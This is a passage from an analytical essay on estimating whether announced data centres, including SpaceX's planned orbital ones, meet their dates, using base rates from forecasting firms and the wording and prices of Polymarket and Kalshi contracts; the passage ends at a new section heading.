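In the table, companies met three of the 11 dates, or four if finishing Building 4 without its chips running counts. That is 27% to 36%, close to the upper end of the range for Musk. The similarity means little, partly because three of the 11 dates come from one Nebius project and five from Abilene. Knuhtsen and colleagues, whose firm sells forecasts of delays, also chose Nebius, Core Scientific and New Mexico because they were late, while Oracle chose which early deliveries to tell its investors about. Calculating a fair on-time rate would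 require a list of every project due in a given year, made before the outcomes were known.

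## How often announced data centres open on time

Several firms list the data centres due in a given year. Readers can use such a list to work out a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. In 2026 the firms disagreed publicly about delays. In February, Wang (2026) reported in *Data center outlook*, for the research firm Sightline Climate, that 30% to 50% of the capacity due worldwide that year was unlikely to open on time. In June, SemiAnalysis replied that its own forecast had hardly changed in six months. Much of the dispute is about which projects belong in the reference class.

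### The outside view

Daniel Kahneman encountered the planning fallacy while working with a team in Israel on a school curriculum about decision-making. Everyone on the team, including an expert on curricula, guessed that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

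Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They called the team's estimate an inside view because it started from the project's own plan, whereas an outside view starts from the results of similar projects. The expert had known those results but had not used them in his own guess.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting, which he described in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The forecaster picks enough similar past projects to give meaningful statistics, works out how their results were spread, and places the new project within that spread. Half of past British rail projects cost at least 40% more than planned, and a fifth cost at least 57% more. A planner who accepts a 50% risk of going over budget therefore adds 40% to the estimate, and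 one who accepts only a 20% risk adds 57%. The same method works for dates.

Choosing the set of comparable projects is the hard part. A data centre combines a building, computers and a power supply, and Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner found very different records for these types of project in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which draws on more than 16,000 projects.

| Kind of project | Average cost overrun | Share that overran by 50% or more |
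|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 73% | 18% |
| Buildings | 62% | 39% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 16% | 14% |
| Pipelines | 14% | 9% |
| Power transmission | 8% | 4% |

These figures are for cost. About 48% of all projects in the collection met their budget and 8.5% met both budget and date, so fewer than one in five of those that met their budget also finished on time. None of these figures is an on-time rate for data centres, which has to come from counting how many data centres opened on time.

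### What each firm counted

Sightline tracks 777 projects larger than 50 MW announced worldwide since January 2024. About 140 of them, with 16 GW of capacity, were due in 2026. In February about 5 GW of that was under construction, and the firm could see no building work on the other 11 GW. Its forecast of 30% to 50% is based partly on 2025, when 110 projects were due.

Reports differ on what happened to those 110 projects. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reported that 26% of projects were delayed and another 10% were quietly moved to later dates. In its own press release, Sightline Climate (2026) applied the 26% to capacity and the 10% to projects. If both figures count projects, about 29 ran late, 11 changed their dates, and the other 64% kept their original dates. If the 26% is a share of capacity, the two figures can't be added, and a few very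 large sites could account for most of the delayed capacity.

The forecast also changed as it spread. Wang said at one point that it "wouldn't be surprising" if 30% to 50% of the capacity ended up late. Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) reported that the firm estimated 30% to 50% of the projects would slip to 2027 or later. By April, TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* had added cancellations and narrowed the claim to the United States. Sightline had found only nine cancelled projects in its database, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). But Wang told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead, so some of the late projects may never open.

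Sightline forecast that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would be late, which is more optimistic than its own construction figures suggest. The firm puts the usual building time at 12 to 18 months, and only ten months of the year remained when it published. If none of the 11 GW without visible work could open in time, 69% of the year's capacity would be late. For the forecast to hold, some builders would have to work much faster than usual, or some of the 11 GW would have to be further along than the list showed.

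In April, the satellite-analysis firm SynMax put almost 40% of American data-centre projects at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* (2026). Tom's Hardware described the expected delays as longer than three months. According to SynMax's later report, *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), the firm compares progress on the ground with the date a company gave investors or the date listed by IIR Energy, which tracks industrial projects. The 40% is therefore a prediction based on how the sites looked in April. The remaining 60% isn't an on-time rate, since it could include sites up to three months late.

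The longest record comes from Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), which uses schedules from the data firm Aterio. In the past, about 72% of American data centres scheduled to open within four quarters did so on time. The bank's analysts expected only about 60% of the capacity due within the next year, and about 50% of the capacity due over the next two years, to open on time.

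| Count | Reference class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline, 2025 | 110 large projects worldwide | 64% to 74% on time, if the figures count projects |
| Sightline, 2026 forecast | About 140 large projects worldwide, 16 GW | 50% to 70% of capacity on time |
| SynMax, April 2026 | American projects | About 60% not expected to be more than three months late |
| Goldman Sachs, past years | American data centres due within four quarters | 72% on time |
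| Goldman Sachs, forecast | American capacity due within one year | About 60% on time |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | Sites that large cloud companies build for themselves in North America | Forecast for the end of 2026 moved by about 1% in six months |

The figures in the first five rows are fairly close, considering how differently the firms counted. The SemiAnalysis figure instead measures how much a forecast changed.

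### SemiAnalysis's reply

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's list both misses real construction and includes projects that were never likely to open in 2026. They estimate from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction for themselves, not counting anything outside developers were building.

Other firms' totals support the charge that Sightline misses a lot. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW opened worldwide in 2025, according to Axios, while Goldman Sachs gives 8.5 GW for the United States alone, and SynMax about 11 GW. Sightline's rules explain part of the difference, since it leaves out sites of 50 MW or less and anything announced before 2024. The second rule also biases the sample toward projects with short schedules. Any project on the list that was due in 2025 had been announced no more than two years earlier, and a project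 announced in 2022 for the same year, with more time to build, is left out.

Knuhtsen and colleagues give three examples of speculative projects. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work there. APR Energy planned to begin a 400 MW campus in Texas in early 2026 while it was still looking for a customer. Cloudburst, also in Texas, promised 50 MW of a 1.2 GW campus by the third quarter of 2026, but some public estimates list the whole campus as due that year. If the 50 MW were late, an analyst who made the same mistake would count 1,200 MW as late. Knuhtsen and colleagues do not show that Sightline made this mistake, or that these three projects are on its list.

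Companies also announce more data centres than they intend to build. Goldman Sachs analysts note that developers often apply in several regions at once and go ahead only at the best site. If a company announces three sites to get one data centre, and that one opens on time, two-thirds of its announcements have failed even though it got what it wanted. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, although the state's record demand was about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the data-centre requests there to be phantom demand.

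Over six months, SemiAnalysis's capacity forecast for the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for the large cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for sites that developers build and lease out. But a steady forecast can still be wrong, and it can stay steady while individual sites slip if the forecaster allowed for delays at the start or if other sites open early. The forecast is also for total capacity, which matters to a supplier of transformers, while someone checking an executive's date wants to know about one site.

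All of these firms sell products that their published figures help to promote. Sightline released its figures in a press release launching a newsletter, and it keeps the project-level data for clients. SynMax sells satellite monitoring, and its June report estimated that delays would cost companies over $3 billion in earnings by the end of 2027. Alarming figures like that help to sell monitoring. SemiAnalysis sells the forecast that it advertised as steady. Outsiders cannot rescore the projects without the full lists.

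It also helps to check whether two reports share one source. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) credited a firm called Currence with an outlook covering 777 projects that total 190 GW. Of the 16 GW due in 2026, 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW showed no visible progress. These are Sightline's figures from five months earlier, so the article is not a second survey.

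### Starting and finishing

A data centre can open on time only if somebody starts building it. The probability of a punctual opening therefore splits into two parts:

P(opens on time) = P(construction starts) × P(on time, given a start)

The next table uses invented numbers for 100 announced projects.

| Builder | Announced | Started | On time | On time, given a start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 20 | 20 | 18 | 90% |
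| New | 80 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The overall on-time rate is 40% × 70%, or 28%, so 72% of announced projects miss their dates. Among projects by experienced builders, 10% do. Analysts can correctly report either figure, depending on which projects they count.

Developers first said that nearly 600 projects, totalling over 30 GW, would open in 2026. By April, SynMax considered about 200 of them, totalling around 10 GW, still likely to do so, or about one in three by either measure. Yet among 138 American projects due in 2025, the median time from first structure to opening was five months shorter than older planning models assumed. *The US data center boom isn't dying* (Business Report, 2026) attributes the difference to developers usually having secured labour, equipment and money by the time crews break ground.

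SynMax's one in three is already an estimate of how many projects will open in the year, so it includes delays during construction as well as projects that never start. Goldman Sachs' 72% probably also includes some projects that had not started. Multiplying the two figures to conclude that 24% of announced projects open on time would therefore count the same failures twice.

The five-month gain doesn't measure how often sites open on time. If a developer promises to finish a site seven months faster than the old models and finishes it five months faster, the site is two months late. SynMax also left extreme delays out of its medians.

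Both rates have to come from the same projects, because even a correct rate from another sample can mislead if the mix of builders differs. In the invented example, multiplying the 40% of all listed projects that started by the 90% rate for experienced builders gives 36% instead of 28%.

If SynMax is right that a third of the projects open on time, at least a third must have started. If half started, the on-time rate among those that started is 67% (1/3 ÷ 0.5). If only 40% did, it is 83%. SynMax did not publish the number that started, so the actual rate can't be calculated.

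### How long building takes

Published building times range from one year to more than four, mostly because the firms start and stop the clock at different points.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | Construction | Opening | 12 to 18 months |
| SynMax | Land clearing | Completion | 18 months (median) |
| Goldman Sachs | Permits secured | Completion | 18 to 24 months |
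| Knuhtsen and colleagues | Land purchase | Delivery | Can exceed 4 years |

Goldman Sachs' analysts think heavy spending could cut their estimated time to as little as a year. The end point also varies. Epoch AI found in company disclosures that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the first chips run.

Getting equipment and a grid connection can take longer than constructing the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, and Business Report gives an average wait of more than three years for one type of transformer. A developer who starts ordering when crews clear the land will not finish in 18 months, so projects built that quickly did much of their waiting before construction.

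The median still gives a quick test of a date. IIR Energy listed about 37 GW of American capacity as due in 2027, but Business Report reported that crews had not begun clearing land for about 20 GW of it as of 4 August 2026. With 17 months left and an 18-month median, fewer than half of those sites would finish by the end of 2027 even if crews had arrived at all of them the next day. SynMax expected total completions in the low 20s of gigawatts, roughly 60% of the listed capacity.

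A comparison between years had already shown the same warning sign. By June 2024, 18 months ahead, about half of the projects that companies had originally promised for the last quarter of 2025 had cleared land. By June 2026, much of the group due in the last quarter of 2027 had not done so.

### Evidence from late 2026

The figures published by early December did not show which forecast for 2026 was closer. According to Goldman Sachs, American sites added 2.2 GW in the first quarter, and it expected another 11.5 GW by December. That total of 13.7 GW is almost the same as the 13.6 GW it calls scheduled, so it is unclear whether its forecast allowed for delays. SynMax's April forecast was about 10 GW. At the first quarter's pace, the year's total would be 8.8 GW, but openings may well have sped up.

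SynMax's June report gives some support to each side. It found several projects ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, as SemiAnalysis would predict for sites already under construction. It also found that companies had put off about 4.5 GW to late 2027.

The evidence from the autumn mostly concerns obstacles. In *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, Martucci (2026) reported on 29 September that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, threatened even projects backed by big technology companies. This weighs somewhat against Knuhtsen and colleagues' view that leading companies can work around such problems.

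Opposition may matter more now than it did in June, when they pointed out that most local bans on data centres covered places where hardly anyone planned to build. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and developers planned less than 5 MW there. But Wilden (2026) reports in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* that after the November midterm elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where large sites are under way. The estimate covers plans for any date, so it is more relevant to 2028 than to 2026.

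A base rate from 2025 may be too generous for later years. Wang told Latitude Media that developers planned the 2025 projects before the worst shortages of labour and equipment, and that a quarter of them still ran late. Faster construction, however, makes delays less likely. A fair test of the 2026 forecasts would take the projects and dates on a list from February, score each one in January 2027, and count cancelled projects as misses.

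### Choosing a reference class

In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrower classes contain fewer projects, which makes their statistics less reliable. If the true on-time rate is 70%, the rate in a sample of 110 projects will typically be off by about four percentage points, and the rate in a sample of ten by about 14. One company's gas-powered sites in Texas would be very similar to its next such site, but there would be far too few of them to give a reliable rate.

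For data centres, the stage of the project should come first, because it makes the largest difference.

| Stage | Starting probability of opening on time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No site work, under a year left | Close to zero | Typical building times are 12 to 24 months |
| No site work, more time left | Probably below one in three | SynMax's one in three includes sites already under way |
| Due within a year, stage unknown | 60% to 72% | Goldman Sachs' forecast and past record |
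| Due within a year, under construction with power secured | Probably above 72% | The 72% is an average that includes weaker projects |

The second and fourth rows assume that projects under construction open on time more often than those that aren't. This is likely, but no firm has published the two rates side by side. Prefabricated structures such as Meta's tents are an exception to the first row.

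The next factor is the builder. A large cloud company building for itself belongs towards the top of its range, and a newcomer without a customer belongs at the bottom or below it. Established developers can also finish late. QTS, which publishes the status of its projects, has announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that was still under construction in early 2026, though QTS had committed to finishing it by the end of 2025, according to Latitude Media.

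Power supply can override both. Nearly half of the projects that Sightline tracks have not disclosed how they will get electricity. Such a site is best treated as not yet started, even if walls are going up. A data centre that depends on a new pipeline, substation or air permit can't open until the slowest of these is ready, so its date should be judged against how long similar pipelines, substations or permits have taken. Sites that rely only on their own generation make up about 3% of those due in 2026, so there are few past cases to compare them with.

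When the narrow class has few cases, the reader can blend it with the broad one. Suppose a builder has met three of four dates and the rate for all projects at that stage is 60%. Counting the broad rate as ten cases, six of them on time, gives (3 + 6) ÷ (4 + 10), or 64%. Ten is a judgement, and a smaller number makes sense if the reader thinks the builder is unlike the rest.

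## Whether a market's question matches the executive's claim

A base rate describes a group of projects, while a market price concerns a single event. The price can therefore be more informative about one site or satellite, provided that a contract covers the event the executive promised. A small difference in wording can make a contract settle No when the executive keeps the date, or Yes when the executive misses it.

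### Which claims have a contract

Kalshi and Polymarket each list a contract on whether a data centre will be in orbit by a given date. Polymarket also opened a contract on whether Google and SpaceX would announce a deal about orbital data centres by the end of 2026. Manifold, where people trade with play money, has a market on when data centres in space will reach 10 GW.

The Manifold question comes closest to something an executive said. In June 2026 Musk set out a plan to reach 10 GW in about two and a half years, or around the end of 2028. Manifold's *When will there be ≥10GW of data center capacity in space?* counts the power used by computing equipment and its cooling, not solar panel capacity, and requires each facility to have run for at least 30 consecutive days. It counts all operators' facilities, so other companies could help reach the threshold. It would also be the wrong test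 if Musk meant 10 GW a year rather than 10 GW in total.

The contract on Google and SpaceX concerns an announcement, the earliest stage of any project. According to the rules reproduced on Orrery, a site that republishes market data, "launch agreements" count as well as partnerships and joint ventures. The contract could resolve Yes if the companies officially announced that Google had booked a SpaceX rocket for a test. The headline of Webull's *SpaceX, Google to Announce Partnership to Build Orbital Data Centers?* (2026) suggests a much larger project. The odds peaked at 81%, stood at 53% in late June and fell to 13% by 23 July. This drop is not evidence that any satellite will launch later than planned.

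A contract about a data centre on the ground is harder to write than one about a rocket launch, which anyone can follow, because few people outside the company know how much power the building draws. Suppose an exchange had asked whether Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW in January 2026 and had relied on news reports. Teslarati repeated Musk's claim that it had, Tom's Hardware doubted it, and SpaceX published figures only in June. The contract could have paid out on a false claim months before anyone could show it was false.

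A reader checking a date for Stargate, Colossus 2, Meta's Prometheus, or a nuclear or fusion plant meant to power a data centre should search the exchanges for the site, the company and the power supplier, because a contract's title may mention only one of them. A contract about the company is no substitute for one about the site. Traders had traded $319,365 on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* by November 2026, but readers will learn little from the answer about when Amazon will finish the New Carlisle site it runs for Anthropic.

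### The rules for an orbital data centre

Polymarket's *AI data center in space by...?* has one contract for the end of 2026 and another for the end of 2027. Each settles Yes if a rocket "successfully places a qualifying orbital data center into Earth's orbit" by 11:59 pm Eastern Time on December 31 of its year. To qualify, a spacecraft must carry "at least 100 data-center-grade AI accelerators" or similar chips and be intended to provide computing services, but the rules do not require it to be switched on.

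Without the minimum of 100 chips, the answer would arguably have been Yes when the market opened on 14 May 2026, because companies had already put smaller machines in orbit. According to Polymarket, the start-up Starcloud had trained a language model in space in late 2025, and Axiom Space had launched its first orbital data-centre units in January 2026.

Kalshi's contract requires at least 1 MW of computing equipment running workloads on one spacecraft or one cluster of spacecraft that orbit together. SpaceX reported roughly 2 kW of server power per chip for Colossus 2. At that rate, the 100 chips in Polymarket's contract would need about 0.2 MW, a fifth of Kalshi's minimum.

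Each of SpaceX's satellites is too small to reach 1 MW on its own. The company calls the planned fleet Starmind and its first design AI1. SpaceX's *Starmind* lists AI1 with an average of 120 kW for computing and a peak of 150 kW. Musk raised both figures on 16 July, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), a retailer's blog post. The number of satellites needed also depends on whether the megawatt is an average or a peak.

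| Figures for one satellite | Average power | Satellites for 1 MW | Peak power | Satellites for 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's page | 120 kW | 9 | 150 kW | 7 |
| Musk in July | about 160 kW | 7 | about 250 kW | 4 |
| System announced in August | 175 kW | 6 | Not given | Not given |

Weight should not prevent SpaceX from launching that many at once. Its page gives 70 kW of computing per ton, so an AI1 at the original power would weigh about two tons. Nine would weigh under 20 tons, far less than the 100 tons or more that SpaceX says Starship will carry. The schedule is a bigger obstacle. SpaceX plans to start making AI satellites in large numbers "as soon as late 2027", which would leave only weeks to build, launch and start up a cluster before Kalshi's deadline.

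### What Musk's launch would settle

On 24 August 2026 Musk promised a launch in the fourth quarter of 2027. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September that the first satellites would go up in 2027 (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner Than*). Both 2027 contracts fit Musk's date well because their deadline is the last day of the fourth quarter.

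Even if a satellite launched on time, both Polymarket's and Kalshi's contracts could settle No. Kalshi's would stay at No if only one satellite flew, and Polymarket's could settle No because the satellite Musk described would carry too few chips.

On the day of Musk's post, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the first Starmind satellite would use an adapted version of its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. The ground version holds 72 Rubin GPUs, which do the AI work, and 36 Vera CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads*. The GPUs alone fall short of 100. Including the CPUs brings the total to 108, but Polymarket's rules require AI accelerators or "substantially equivalent compute processors", and a general-purpose CPU is hard to describe that way.

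A holder of Yes could also argue that the satellite would carry 144 GPUs. Each Rubin GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, and in 2025 Nvidia counted them separately and called the planned rack NVL144. Nvidia has since gone back to counting 72, which favours No, though the adapted version could have a different number of chips.

The outcome for each contract depends on what flies by 31 December 2027.

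| What happens | Musk's date | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX launches one satellite with 72 GPUs | Met | No on a plain count, but open to dispute | No |
| SpaceX launches nine such satellites, which fly together and run workloads | Met | Probably Yes, although no single satellite holds 100 GPUs | Yes |
| SpaceX launches one satellite with 100 GPUs, which never switches on | Met, if a launch is enough | Yes | No |
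| SpaceX is late, and another company launches a 0.2 MW satellite with 100 GPUs | Missed | Yes | No |
| SpaceX launches its first satellite in January 2028 | Missed | No | No |

The second row is hard to judge under Polymarket's definition, which covers "any spacecraft, satellite, or equivalent technology", because a group of satellites is only arguably one of these. The fourth row is possible because the contract covers any company.

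A Yes on Polymarket could therefore be more or less likely than Musk meeting his date. Kalshi's contract is easier to compare with his date, because if a megawatt is running in orbit by the end of 2027, SpaceX has almost certainly launched its first satellite by then. So Musk should be at least about as likely to meet his date as Kalshi's contract is to resolve Yes, and may be much more likely.

### The prices for the end of 2027

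Kalshi's contract for the end of 2027 traded at about 6 cents on 28 May 2026. Polymarket's price was much higher throughout the summer.

| Date in 2026 | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | 38 cents | |
| 18 May | 29 cents | |
| 28 May | | About 6 cents |
| June | 17.5 cents | |
| 23 August | 25 cents | |

The 38-cent price is the least reliable, because traders had exchanged only $201 on that contract when Polymarket displayed it. Orrery showed 29% a day later. Struct's market-data page, *AI data center in space by*, lists trades from May, most of them for a few dollars each at 27 to 29 cents. The June price comes from *AI data center in space by December 31, 2027?*, which relays Polymarket's odds.

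Taking 29 cents as the nearest earlier price, the gap between the exchanges was 23 cents. If prices are read as probabilities, and if a Yes on Kalshi would nearly always mean a Yes on Polymarket, the two fit together as follows:

P(Kalshi Yes) = P(Polymarket Yes) × P(Kalshi Yes, given Polymarket Yes)

With 6% and 29%, the last term is 6 ÷ 29, or about 21%. The wording can explain the whole gap if traders thought that, once somebody had put 100 chips in orbit by the end of 2027, there was a one-in-five chance that somebody would also have a megawatt running there. That is generous, because Musk's date leaves three months at most. With the June price of 17.5 cents, the term rises to 34%, which is harder to defend but not absurd.

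The two prices do not show that traders on the two exchanges disagreed, or prove that wording caused the gap. Polymarket's price moved by about 20 cents between mid-May and June, nearly as much as the gap between the exchanges, and the traders who set the May price could not have known the design of a satellite that SpaceX described in June.

The August price raises a different problem because traders may have disagreed about whether SpaceX's satellite would count. Musk had mentioned the 72-GPU rack in July, so a careful trader could have seen that the satellite might not qualify, but others may have bet on the title alone. Suppose that other companies contribute five percentage points to the 25% price. If traders were sure that SpaceX's satellite would count, the remaining 20 points would mean a 20% chance that it launches on time. If they gave it an even chance of counting, the same 20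 points would mean a 40% chance, because a launch would settle the market Yes only half the time. Nobody can tell from the price which of these the traders believed.

A contract's rules are more reliable than a summary of them. The page that relayed the 17.5% price said the contract "likely requires functional systems processing genuine AI workloads", but Polymarket requires only a successful launch. The page also marked the contract as settled on 11 June, although people were still trading it in August.

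### Who decides, and how a dispute can arise

Under Polymarket's rules, the main source for resolving the orbital contract is "a consensus of credible reporting." UMA token holders vote on disputed outcomes, and they can also hold bets on the result.

The best-known dispute over what counts as a consensus of credible reporting came from a 2025 Polymarket market, where traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. In late June he appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Some traders proposed resolving the market as Yes, others objected, and the token holders voted No. Polymarket's position was that credible reporting had not reached a consensus that it was a suit. Everyone had seen the same photographs, so the dispute was about the meaning of "suit".

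A launch in late 2027 could produce the same kind of argument. Reporters already call satellites like AI1 "orbital data centers," so many would probably announce that the first one had arrived. Nvidia's count of 72 GPUs would be public too. The voters would have to choose between the satellite's usual name and the number in the rules. They should follow the rules, but a trader on either side is also betting on how they will vote.

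Kalshi's staff settle its contracts without a public vote. *ROCKETORBIT*, the terms of a similar Kalshi contract on whether a named rocket will reach a stable orbit, lists the sources staff may use, including SpaceX, Blue Origin, NASA, other government agencies and 15 news organisations.

That list works well for a rocket, because several of those sources can track it independently. It would work less well for a megawatt of computing. Observers on the ground could count the satellites and estimate the size of their solar panels, but hardly anyone except the operator would know whether the chips were running. If a contract on computing power can be resolved on the operator's word, a company can settle a market meant to test its own executive's claim by saying it met the date.

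### Checks on the wording

Before using a price, a reader should write down the executive's claim and compare it with the contract's full rules on five points.

1. Event. Find out whether an announcement, a launch or a running system settles the contract, and whether another company's project would count.
2. Threshold. Work out whether the hardware the executive described would pass. One satellite with 72 GPUs fails both a minimum of 100 chips and a minimum of 1 MW, which a reader can discover only by doing the sums.
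3. Date. Check the last day, the time zone and what happens to later corrections. Kalshi's rocket contract ignores revisions made after it expires, so a mistaken report that nobody corrects in time could stand.
4. Source. Ask who would be able to observe the event, and whether the executive's own company is on the list.
5. Partial success. Look for what the rules do with a satellite that reaches orbit but fails, a cluster that is half complete, or a test. Google sent AI chips into orbit in a test that Barrett (2026), in *Could AI data centers run in space?*, reported on 1 October. That satellite would satisfy Polymarket's rules only if it carried at least 100 qualifying chips and Google had launched it to provide computing services.

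## Who trades on these questions and what they know

Even when a contract matches an executive's claim word for word, its price can be uninformative, because the price depends on what the traders know and how much money they will risk.

### How a price gathers knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument that markets pool knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that the facts an economy depends on are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a little about one place and time. In his example, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and users everywhere economise without needing to know why.

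A prediction market could do the same for a data centre. An engineer who knows that the substation is six months late sells Yes contracts, the price falls, and a reader learns that something is wrong. But manufacturers buy tin because they need it, so their knowledge reaches the price through ordinary business. The engineer doesn't need the contract and has to go out of their way to trade it.

Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom's 1985 model describes how informed traders' knowledge enters a price. In the model, a dealer cannot tell informed traders from uninformed ones. Suppose the dealer gives a site a 50% chance of opening on time, one trader in five knows whether it will, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the site will open on time, 60% of traders buy Yes (the informed 20% and half of the other 80%). If it will not, only 40% do. A purchase is therefore evidence for Yes and a sale is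 evidence against it, so to avoid losing money the dealer has to charge at least 60 cents for Yes and pay no more than 40.

Each purchase raises the dealer's estimate and each sale lowers it. If the site will open on time, the estimate passes 95% after about 40 trades on average. If only one trader in fifty is informed, it takes about 3,700 trades.

Albert Kyle's model has a single informed trader who can choose how much to buy. Large orders push the price up, so this trader buys less, which also makes the order harder to distinguish from the random ones. After one round of trading, outsiders' uncertainty, measured as variance, has fallen by only half. Informed traders in both models profit at the expense of uninformed ones, so people have little reason to do research in a market with few uninformed traders.

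### How much money is involved

Contracts on AI infrastructure have attracted very little trading. Struct and Orrery (2026) give figures for one such contract, each on a page titled *Google x SpaceX agree to put data centers in space*, and Polymarket gives figures for another. *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang's odds of returning at 11%* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives the figure for Nvidia and links to a Fortune report on the midterm elections.

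| Question | Amount traded | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Google and SpaceX announce an orbital agreement by the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | $45 | Mid-June 2026 |
| The same question | About $1,700 | 18 August 2026 |
| AI data centre in orbit by the end of 2027 (Polymarket) | $14,670 | August 2026 |
| Nvidia's next chief executive (Polymarket) | Over $11 million | 23 November 2026 |
| US midterm elections (Kalshi) | About $1.4 billion | November 2026 |

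Trading on the midterms was about 95,000 times as large as trading on the question of an orbital data centre by the end of 2027. The midterm figure covers many races, but a single question can draw as much. Polymarket's market on the winner of the 2024 presidential election drew more than $3 billion.

On 18 August, open orders on the Google and SpaceX question totaled $967. Someone who knew the companies were about to sign could have traded against no more than that before waiting for new offers, which is a small reward for a week of research, let alone for risking a job.

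### When a price repeats the announcement

If traders know only what the company has announced, the price reflects that announcement and how much they discount it. A news story may quote the odds beside the executive's date as if the two came from separate sources, and other traders may read that story before they trade.

The discount shows that traders did not take the date at face value, but a reader can make the same correction from the executive's record. A reader who has already used Bayes' theorem to adjust for Musk's post would count the same evidence twice by adjusting again for a price based on that post.

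Polymarket's page for the orbital contract shows how easily this can happen. The summary of recent developments below the rules relies heavily on companies' own plans: SpaceX's satellite design and FCC application, and Google's intention to launch prototypes in 2027.

The contracts on Google and SpaceX also began with a news report. On 12 May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two companies were in advanced talks about launching orbital data centres. Polymarket's description of its June contract linked that report to a 50.5% chance that they would announce an agreement by 30 June. A price so close to 50% may also mean that nobody had yet made a serious offer to buy or sell the contract.

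By 16 May the price was 22 cents. Orrery recorded swings of up to ten points around that date, although it showed no recent trades. The odds can move without a trade because Polymarket displays a midpoint, which one person can shift by withdrawing an offer.

The odds on the contract with the December deadline fell from 81% to 13% by 23 July. In mid-June that contract had recorded four trades by four people. Total trading was only about $1,700 in August, so a few hundred dollars could have caused much of the fall.

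Some of the decline was predictable, because each week without an announcement left less time for one. If an announcement had been equally likely on each remaining day, odds of 53% in late June would have fallen to about 47% by 23 July. Traders may have heard that the talks had stalled, but with so little money involved, the price is poor evidence that they had.

The fall does not prove that 81% was too high at the time either. Even if 81 cents was a fair price, the chance of it falling to 13 cents before the outcome was known could have been as high as 22%, since 22% × 13 + 78% × 100 is about 81.

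### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

Thin trading can't explain why the markets missed Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive. He stepped down on 12 November 2026 amid a scandal over his private life, and the board reinstated him on 23 November.

Traders had also been wrong about Huang's departure. Three days before he left, they expected him to stay (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now*). On 16 November, after reports that he was already discussing a comeback, the odds that he would be back by next year stood at 40% (Pringle, 2026, *Nvidia stock teeters again*). On Sunday 22 November, the evening before his return, Polymarket traders gave him about an 11% chance of being the next chief executive, slightly behind the Nvidia executive Ian Buck. His odds rose to about 19% early on Monday and to 97% when Nvidia confirmed his return.

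A handful of directors made the decision, and outsiders' bets, though worth millions of dollars, could not reveal it in advance. Investors in Nvidia's shares, who trade far larger sums, had not expected it either, since the shares were up almost 35% on Monday morning (Shalev, 2026, *Someone could pocket $261,000 on a Kalshi bet on Huang's Return*).

An event with an 11% chance happens about one time in nine, so one surprise is only weak evidence that the price was wrong. Suppose a reader thought the right figure, given what the public knew, was equally likely to be 11% or 33%. Huang's return is three times as likely under the higher figure, so the reader should now be 75% confident in that figure. To learn whether prices of 11 cents are usually too low, the reader would need many such cases, including those where the unlikely event did not happen. Grigera Naón lists other misses, including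 the Texas governor's race and Brazil's presidential runoff, but also notes that the markets were right about most House and Senate races.

Some traders may have known more than the public. At about 4:10 pm on Sunday, someone spent $39,000 within one second on 300,000 Kalshi contracts on Huang, which paid out $300,000. Nvidia's filing dates the event to that Sunday, and President Trump said he had persuaded the board that day.

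Between Friday's close and Monday morning, buyers put $517,036 into Kalshi's contract, according to Shalev, but its price rose from about 11 cents to 17. Trump publicly called for Huang's return on Sunday night, which may explain part of the rise. If insiders were among the buyers, they moved the price less than a tenth of the way to $1.

### Employees who know the schedule

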